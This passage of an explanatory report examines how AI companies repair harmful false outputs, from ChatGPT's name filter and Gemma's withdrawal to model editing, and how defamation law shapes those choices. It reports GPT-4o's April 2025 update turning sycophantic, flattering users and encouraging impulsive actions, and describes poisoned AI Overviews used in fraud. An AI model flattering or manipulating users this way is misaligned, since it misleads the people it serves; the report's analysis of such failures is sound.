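| Blocking a name or query | Days to weeks | Only the listed words | True answers that contain the same words |
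| Adding an instruction or a referral | Hours to weeks | Every conversation on the topic, if the model or the reader follows it | Little |
| Withdrawing a feature or model, or restoring an older version | Days to about a month | Everything the withdrawn product would have written | Its correct answers too |
| Editing a stored fact | No known use in the incidents below | One fact, in some wordings | Other facts, especially after many edits |
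| Retraining | Months | Potentially a whole class of errors | Sometimes things that worked before |

### Blocking a name

In early 2023 members of the public told Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, that ChatGPT was listing him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. Hood had worked for the firm involved, which belonged to Australia's central bank. His lawyers said he had alerted the authorities to the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) reports that OpenAI ended the dispute in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements.

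An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes the filter as hard-coded. The filter checks the model's output and stops the reply if a listed name appears, whatever the context. The user sees a message such as "I'm unable to produce a response." By December 2024 users had found six blocked names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* gives likely reasons for the blocks, some of them guesses. The law professor Jonathan Turley had complained about false statements, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about getting ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had not complained or asked for a block, and did not know why he was on the list. OpenAI lifted the block on a fifth name, David Mayer, and said a tool had flagged it by mistake, according to Deccan Herald.

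A name filter blocks any falsehood about Hood that includes his name, even if nobody has reported it yet. It also blocks every true statement that names him or anyone who shares his name. A teacher who pasted in a class list that included a David Faber, another of the six filtered names, would have got an error message.

Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, notes that the filter applied only to ChatGPT and not to OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. A product built on the same model could therefore still have called Hood a criminal.

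Blocks can outlast the problem they were meant to solve. In April 2025, about two years after Jonathan Turley's complaint, the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) repeatedly asked ChatGPT who he was and got no answer. The group called this censorship, but it seems at least as likely that the block remained because nobody had reviewed it.

OpenAI responded similarly to a much smaller error. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts. Techdirt suspects that blocks are the cheapest way to deal with legal threats, but doubts that they can work at scale. Blocking six names protects those six people and some of their namesakes, but makes ChatGPT useless for questions about them.

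### Blocking a query

The first wave of AI Overviews errors, in May 2024, had identifiable causes. Google traced advice about eating rocks to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Almost nobody else had written about the question, so the summary relied on that page. The suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza came from a discussion forum.

Within about a week of the screenshots spreading, Google made more than a dozen changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, used less satire and fewer forum posts where they could mislead, and showed fewer summaries on health topics. These changes apply to classes of questions, so they could prevent errors that no user had yet seen. They also exclude some good forum advice, which Google considers valuable.

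Google also removed individual summaries that broke its content policies, and reported finding such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. This figure is not an error rate, because the policies concern harmful or obscene content and a wrong date would not violate them. It also counts unique queries, so a question that a million people ask has the same weight as one that a single person asks.

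The health limits did not prevent further errors. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that summaries about liver tests listed "normal" ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with liver disease might think they were healthy and skip further care. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that summaries no longer appeared for two searches, which asked for the normal range of "liver blood tests" and of "liver function tests".

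After Google removed the faulty medical results from AI Overviews, reworded queries still brought up the same information. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust found that "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for "liver function test", did so, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* also reports that slight rewording was enough. A few weeks earlier, the summary about MacIsaac had likewise still appeared when the query was reworded. Google wrote in 2024 that it does not simply fix queries one by one, but in both cases the visible repair covered little more than the reported wording.

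Google disputes that much needed repair, telling Gizmodo that its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That may be true of the numbers, since a range can be right for one patient and wrong for another. If so, removing the summary was a crude response, because it also withheld the range from people for whom it was right. Giving separate ranges by age and sex would have addressed the complaint directly.

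AI Overviews have caused further problems in 2026. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting a ruling over summaries that falsely linked two German publishers to scams. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes an Oregon man who, with a partner, allegedly defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. The FBI says he used manipulated AI Overviews to convince them that he was a professional football player. Google could block summaries about this man, but that would not stop fraudsters who use other names. A lasting repair would have to make it harder for planted pages to get into the summaries.

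### Instructions and referrals

President Joe Biden withdrew from the US election on 21 July 2024. Within hours, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was generating the false claim that ballot deadlines had passed in nine states, which implied that his party could no longer replace him on the ballot there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that Grok kept generating the claim until 31 July and that, according to state election officials, posts repeating it reached millions of people.

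In a letter of 5 August, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four colleagues from other states asked Elon Musk, X's owner, to change Grok immediately so that it would direct users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site that their national association runs. X chose the federal government's Vote.gov instead, and told the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) about the change on 21 August.

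The referral covers more than the reported error, since it also appears when somebody asks about registration or polling hours. But Fortune (2024) reports that it came before Grok's own answer and did not replace it, so a reader in a hurry could skip the link and believe the false date underneath. The referral also depended on election-related terms, so a question such as "Is it too late to swap the names in Ohio?" might not have triggered it. Grok now runs on much newer models, so the episode is better evidence about referrals than about today's Grok.

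Referrals suit topics where one official source has the answer. There is no Vote.gov for whether a mayor took bribes.

### Withdrawing a feature or a model

Apple's notification summaries condensed news alerts on iPhones. In December 2024, one turned a BBC story into the false headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione for the murder of a health insurance executive. The false BBC headlines appeared beside the broadcaster's logo, as Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports, and the BBC complained. Willison (2024), in *14th December 2024*, gives another example, in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested".

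In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of its operating systems. It told Silicon Republic (2025) that the summaries would return in a later update. Willison understands that a small model on the device wrote them. If so, the repair had to reach each phone as a software update, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once. Users lost little, because the original headlines were short and correct.

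Google's withdrawal of Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, was faster but less complete. On 30 October 2025, US Senator Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma's answer when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. The model had invented a state trooper who alleged non-consensual acts, set the story during a campaign eleven years before her actual one, and linked to news articles that did not exist.

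By 1 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes Google's explanation that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use Google never intended. Developers could still reach the model through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

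In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right that the withdrawal could not affect these. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can publish a better one but cannot make them switch. She also noted that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not make up an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google already knew how to prevent such answers. One question to one other model is weak evidence for that, though it suggests that the error was avoidable.

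Google has since added a new generation of the model to AI Studio. Google's spring 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4*, reports over 400 million downloads of Gemma models since the first release. The announcement describes the security of Google's infrastructure but does not mention false claims about people.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed a fault in GPT-4o

A company can also withdraw a model by restoring the previous version, if that version does not have the fault. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions among the effects. Sycophancy is not itself a factual error, but a sycophantic model will also agree with false beliefs, including ones about medicines.

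OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even this quick repair came after a great many conversations.

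The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The usual automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Because the trial measured approval, it was a poor safeguard against sycophancy, the model's tendency to please users too much. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it now calls wrong.

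OpenAI's own account only partly supports its conclusion that "We can't predict every issue" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle ones. The company had thought of this kind of fault and discouraged it in its written rules for the model, and people who tried the model before launch noticed something. But it had no measurement of the fault and no rule that allowed the testers' impression to stop a release.

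OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and plans an extra trial with volunteers before some launches. More important for factual harms, the company now says that hallucination can block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgment. Previously, it used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. The new promise still leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. It later released GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had higher error rates than its predecessor, according to Aigazine's figures.

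The update had also included work on memory and fresher data, which the rollback presumably removed along with the flattery.

### How quickly companies acted

| Incident | Who raised it | Time to repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, 2023 | Members of the public, then Hood | Within 28 days of his ultimatum | Answers through the API |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Social media users | About a week after the screenshots spread | Errors with other causes |
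| Grok's ballot deadlines, 2024 | State election officials | 10 days from the first error; 31 to the referral | Grok's own answers below the referral |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | The BBC | About a month after the complaint | Summaries for other kinds of app |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI and its users | About 5 days from the start of the release | The faults of the older version |
| Gemma, 2025 | Senator Blackburn | 2 days after her letter | The API and downloaded copies |
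| Liver tests, January 2026 | The Guardian | Roughly a week | Summaries for reworded queries |

Repair has several advantages over prevention. The company already knows of an error that mattered, so it does not have to guess which of many possible errors will. It can act within days, and the side effects fall on few people. A filter on six names affects almost no users, whereas a model that abstains more often also withholds some correct answers. A mistaken block is easy to lift, as OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer" was. A good repair can also cover more than the reported case, as Google's limits on satire did.

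The times in the table make the companies look better than they should, though. The exposure calculation counts days from the first false answer, but that date is known only for Grok and GPT-4o, because a public event or a release started the fault. Gemma may have been capable of inventing the story about Blackburn for months before anybody asked.

Most of the people and organisations that got a repair were well placed to demand one. They include a mayor, a senator, five state officials, the BBC and The Guardian. A private person with the same complaint would have to rely on the feedback button.

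### Editing one fact in the weights

Blocks and referrals don't change the model's weights. Researchers have tried to correct a fact in the weights without retraining the whole model. Some methods attach extra memory to the model, some fine-tune a small part of it, and some train a second network to work out the necessary changes. Others locate the fact in the model and edit it there. The best-known method of this last kind is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022.

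ROME treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads a name, the name produces a pattern of activity, the key *k*. The layer multiplies the key by its weights to get a second pattern, the value *v*, which steers the rest of the network towards an answer. Suppose a model doesn't know that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The edit takes three steps:

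1. The researchers disturb the model's activity while it reads a question about a known fact, then restore it piece by piece. The layers whose restoration brings the right answer back are the ones that matter for recalling facts.
2. They calculate a new value *v\** that makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola".
3. They change the layer's weights so that Stern's key *k\** now produces *v\**, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

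After the edit, the layer's output for any key *k* is

new output(k) = old output(k) + s(k) × (v\* − old output(k\*))

where *s(k)* measures how closely *k* resembles the edited key. It is 1 for Stern's own key and, ideally, close to 0 for unrelated ones. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" produces nearly the same key as the original question, so the edit should usually carry over. "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" starts from a different name, for which *s* may be close to 0, and the model may go on giving its old answer. Researchers call the further facts that ought to change with an edit its ripple effects. A model edited to describe Hood as a whistleblower could still name him when asked who was convicted in the bribery case.

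Published success rates for such edits were around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this apparent success came from lenient tests. They built a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, used editing methods to try to correct the ones a model got wrong, and asked the model again under normal conditions. On average, six methods corrected 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's errors.

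The earlier tests used the same wording for the edit and the check. They also replaced each wrong word with the right one before the model wrote the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. Finally, they cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid whatever followed. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Under the earlier tests, only "April 1st" would be checked, and the edit would count as a success. For ROME on Llama-3-8b, letting the model finish its answer reduced the measured success rate from 78% to 56%, with everything else unchanged.

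A company would also need to make many edits, one after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each model, and the table gives their results for Llama-3-8b. The last column is a score for how well the model kept its answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | One edit, lenient test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
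| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT (a version of ROME for many facts) | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE (extra memory) | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE (extra memory) | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |

ROME, the best method for a single correction, had destroyed the model by the thousandth edit. GRACE did no damage, but it hardly corrected anything. When the researchers made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, each new batch undid part of the earlier ones. Small values of *s* are probably one reason, since a slight effect on other keys adds up over many edits. Making all 1,000 edits at once helped MEMIT, but no method got above 30% that way. A company that repaired complaints as they came in would probably bring back errors it had fixed for earlier complainants.

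The tested models were old ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and newer methods such as AlphaEdit try to limit the side effects. The results are stronger evidence against using the six tested methods for routine repairs than against editing in general.

Even a perfect editing method would be poorly suited to many factual harms, because somebody has to know the true answer and anticipate the question. Gemma probably had no stored falsehood about Blackburn that an edit could have replaced. It lacked the information and generated a plausible story. An edit could insert "nobody has accused her of rape", but fraud would need another edit, and every other senator would need their own edits.

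### Training the model again

Further training can address the tendency to fill such gaps, but not within a week. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, roughly one every ten weeks. A correction that waits for the next update can therefore take months to reach users. Retraining can also introduce a new fault while fixing others, as the April 2025 update did.

Errors sometimes disappear without anyone correcting the model's weights. ChatGPT once generated a story that falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual, as a child murderer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the chatbot has stopped repeating the story. noyb, which filed a complaint, attributes the change to ChatGPT's access to web search. If noyb is right, the repair depends on the model searching the web whenever someone asks about him.

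### What incident records can show

The AI Incident Database collects published reports and groups those about the same event under one number. It lists ChatGPT's blocked names as Incident 855, based on three reports and dated 30 November 2024. This single entry covers six people and a filter that a journalist had already run into in mid-2023. It also records the side effects of a repair, so a count of entries would combine quite different things.

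Another list is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which software summarises and labels news stories. One entry, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), is marked as AI-generated. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. An invented case gets onto his list only if somebody in the courtroom notices it and the judge mentions it in a decision, so the list omits citations that go unnoticed and those in disputes that settle first.

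All of these records undercount, because a harm has to pass several filters to get in:

recorded incidents = harms × share noticed × share that become public × share that an editor adds

If the shares were 10%, 5% and 50% (invented figures), 10,000 harms would produce 25 entries. If people noticed twice as many errors, the same harms would produce 50. A rising count may therefore mean that models are causing more harm, that more people are using them, or that judges and journalists have learned what to look for.

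A count of listed incidents also cannot give an error rate, because the lists do not include the total to divide by, such as the number of answers or of court filings written with AI. Dividing by a company's total traffic would not help much either, because the count would still omit an unknown share of the harms.

Incident records are more useful for finding kinds of error. Hood reported a crime, and ChatGPT named him as one of the culprits. heise online recalls a court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal after confusing him with the subjects of his reporting. Both men's names had appeared near descriptions of crimes that other people committed. After Hood's complaint in 2023, a tester could have listed a few hundred whistleblowers, court reporters, judges and witnesses and asked every new model what crimes each person had committed. That list would not have caught the story about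 Blackburn, which did not start from a real crime, but a second list with leading questions about politicians might have.

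## How liability law affects the choice between prevention and repair

The risk of being sued over a model's false statements gives a lab a reason to prevent them or correct them quickly. Under current US defamation law, a lab risks little by waiting for the first complaint before correcting a false statement about a well-known person, but considerably more by ignoring that complaint. Claims by private individuals and injured users give it more reason to take care before release. Few courts have ruled on these questions, and the two main US cases were decided on quite narrow grounds.

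### What a defamed person has to prove

Defamation is a false statement about a person, made to somebody else, that damages the person's reputation. In the United States, the person suing usually also has to show that the publisher was at fault. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that the standard depends on who is suing. A private individual has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, for example by publishing it despite serious doubts. Actual malice doesn't require spite, but the evidence for it must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

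Notice means that somebody has told the publisher about the falsehood. A lab can hardly know in advance that its model will accuse a particular radio host of embezzlement. Once he complains, the lab knows, and he can use any repetition as evidence of actual malice. Notice can also affect how much a person can recover. In Georgia, someone who never asked for a correction may be unable to collect punitive damages.

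Section 230, a US law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect a company from claims over text its own model generates. If they are right, AI companies have to rely on the ordinary defences to defamation.

### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it could not open links, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway. The summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money, and Walters sued OpenAI. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*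 that Riehl had realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact.
- Walters had not shown negligence, let alone actual malice.
- He could not recover damages. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

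The first ground rested largely on warnings. According to OpenAI's earlier motion to dismiss the case, a line below the text box read that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Riehl had also seen ChatGPT invent things before. In the same conversation, ChatGPT had stated that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit Riehl had asked about began. A less experienced user whose question raised no such suspicions might have had better reason to believe the answer.

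OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors mattered most for the second ground. Its expert testified that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to avoid them, according to the law firm Benesch. Walters did not rebut this testimony or offer evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued instead that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability, not negligence.

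Walters also tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that hardly any defendant had ever shown more awareness of circulating false information. Cason wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. A published error rate therefore doesn't prove actual malice, which helps labs that publish test results.

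AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The ruling does reward both, but unequally, because a warning below the text box costs almost nothing to add. If that warning defeated every claim, defamation law would give labs no reason to test their models. Goldman similarly notes that such lawsuits would be moot if the disclaimers sufficed. He also observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

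Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, had urged Cason to treat disclaimers as only one part of the context. They noted that OpenAI also markets ChatGPT as reliable and warned against what would amount to "categorical immunity". Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, finds the result hard to dispute on its facts but doubts that warnings will keep their force as people come to trust AI more. She adds that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation and the only reader did not believe the accusation.

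### Starbuck's complaints to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained several times before he sued. The table follows his account, which the court had to accept as true at this stage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posts on X that Google's chatbot Bard falsely ties him to a white supremacist, and asks for a correction. A Google employee contacts him the same day. |
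| 22 February 2024 | He posts again, tagging Google's chief executive and a senior AI director. |
| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help without success and has resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | He writes to Google, and its legal department receives the letters. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI tools generate the 22 statements over which he is suing. |
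| 22 October 2025 | He files suit in Delaware. |

The 22 statements include accusations of rape and of stalking a fictitious ex-wife, and claims that he was convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a spokesperson said that most of the allegations related to Bard hallucinations that Google had addressed in 2023. Every statement at issue dates from 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini, though the spokesperson's description may fit the early complaints.

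On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, Delaware lets a claim proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed anybody. The ruling also left undecided whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished the two cases. Cason had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, including what Riehl saw on his screen. Adams had no record of which warnings Google showed to whom, so she did not yet decide what effect they had. Walters also could not show that anyone at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT would write about him, whereas Starbuck says he told Google what its AI was writing about him and it did nothing.

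The letters to the legal department may matter most. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they listed. She thought they might have named the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for the output. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this, because actual malice must exist in the mind of a responsible person, not just somewhere in the company. That person is hard to identify when hundreds of people build a model and none of them writes its answers.

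Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding authority that required Starbuck to do so. The argument may be hard to sustain anyway, because OpenAI's name filter shows that at least a crude repair is possible.

*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) still treated the case's theory of malice as an open question in September. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta settled, so it offers no guidance.

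### A chatbot's output as evidence

Starbuck treats some of the chatbot's answers as admissions. One described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Another gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Google replied that Starbuck could not accuse its AI of routinely lying about him and then ask the court to believe these answers. Google also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the answer about bias.

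Adams let both allegations stand for now. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but, without evidence, would not rule out that the AI could examine its own programming and report on it accurately.

Google has the stronger argument on the technical question. A language model doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations or its developers' intentions, though a company could connect it to records of either. Without those records, an exact figure like 2,843,917 is the kind of detail that models invent. Google's logs could show how many people received the statements, and its internal messages could show what its staff knew.

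Starbuck has better evidence than the chatbot's figure. He says two people approached him in 2025 about things they had learned from Google's AI, and one of them believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot. If he can identify them, he won't need the figure to prove that someone else received a false statement, though he would still have to match what they read to his claim. Repeatedly asking the model neutral questions about him would also be a better test of whether it tends to defame him than asking it if it does.

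Google argues that Starbuck elicited at least some of the answers himself, and that this would "foreclose any claim for defamation". Mind Matters (2025) objects that this blames the person who asks the wrong question. Google's concern is reasonable when someone provokes a falsehood only to sue over it. But people who suspect that a chatbot is defaming them can do little to check except ask it, and they can use its answers to notify the company even if those answers cannot support a claim by themselves.

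### The risk of keeping records

A rule that bases liability on notice gives a lab a strong reason to repair a reported falsehood quickly, but it may also discourage the lab from looking for falsehoods about named people. Suppose a tester asks a new model about 300 whistleblowers and finds that it falsely calls 12 of them criminals. If the lab fixes all 12 errors, it has prevented harm and has a good record to show a court. If it fixes 9 and releases the model, the other 3 people could use the test results as evidence that the lab knew about the errors. A lab that never ran the test would have no such results to hand over.

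This follows from the legal standard, and neither case shows a lab avoiding a test for that reason. Ignorance is also a poor defence against private individuals, including many whistleblowers, because they have to prove only negligence. They could argue that a careful company would have run the test, especially once its competitors did. Competitors' tests would provide the evidence of reasonable practice that Walters lacked.

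*Can AI Defame?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a defence that would weaken the incentives for both prevention and repair. The defence is that hallucinations do not result from human choice, so they cannot meet the intent that actual malice requires. This is persuasive for the first false answer, but much less so after a complaint, when employees choose whether to fix the fault.

### A duty of care before any complaint

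Musser and colleagues proposed a way to judge a company's care without waiting for notice. Courts would borrow from product liability law to assess design decisions made before release, and from agency law, which covers people who act on another's behalf, to assess how the company supervises a model afterwards. Testing a model and acting on the results would count in the company's favour, and failing to test could count against it.

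Lawsuits over medical advice may show how far courts will go in this direction. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over advice ChatGPT gave him before his blood clot. CBS News reports that he accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

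CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes a similar suit by David Rosenthal of Washington. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and dosages, and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was later hospitalised with mental health problems. No court has ruled on the allegations in either suit. The men were users, so their complaints don't depend on reputational damage, but they will probably have to show that the advice changed what they did and that this caused their injuries.

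Courts have had less difficulty when a business misinforms its own customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline in February 2024 (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone had reported the error before.

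The award was only about C$800 and was made against the airline rather than a lab, so its effect on labs is indirect. A business that is liable for what its chatbot says has a reason to check the chatbot's answers against its own rules and to prefer a supplier whose models make fewer mistakes.

### Reporting duties for severe incidents

Two recent sets of rules require AI companies to report incidents, but neither covers most factual harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon. Separate wrong answers about drug doses would not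 meet this definition, even if there were thousands of them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health. A false medical answer could qualify if it contributed to such harm, but a wrong fare or a false date of birth would not. The code also calls for risk assessment before release, but concentrates on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

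### The cost of being sued

A lab can lose money on a case that it wins. OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss *Walters* before it asked for summary judgment, according to Walters (2025), and Goldman counted at least six defence lawyers from three firms. A rough formula for a lab's yearly legal cost is:

legal cost = claims × (cost of defence + chance of losing × damages)

In an invented example, a developer faces 20 claims a year, each costing $2 million to defend and carrying a 5% chance of losing $10 million in damages. The expected total is $50 million a year, of which $40 million is the cost of defence. A measure that prevented half of the claims would save $25 million a year. Testing what a model says about a few hundred whistleblowers and court reporters would cost far less than that. Checking every answer against the web would cost more than it saved on claims, since search fees alone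 came to $5 million a day in the earlier example. Repairing errors promptly could save a similar amount to prevention if it persuaded half of the complainants not to sue.

Volokh and Bambauer say such cases may expose AI companies to many costly lawsuits, and Delaware's permissive rules make it easier for a weak claim to reach the expensive evidence-gathering stage. Critics give more weight to the people harmed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants US courts to hold the companies accountable.

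Expected legal costs include only harms that people sue over. Some people never learn that a model made a false statement about them, and people who lose a few hundred dollars rarely hire a lawyer. A lab that bases its spending on expected legal costs will therefore spend too little on preventing these errors, even if courts decide every case correctly.
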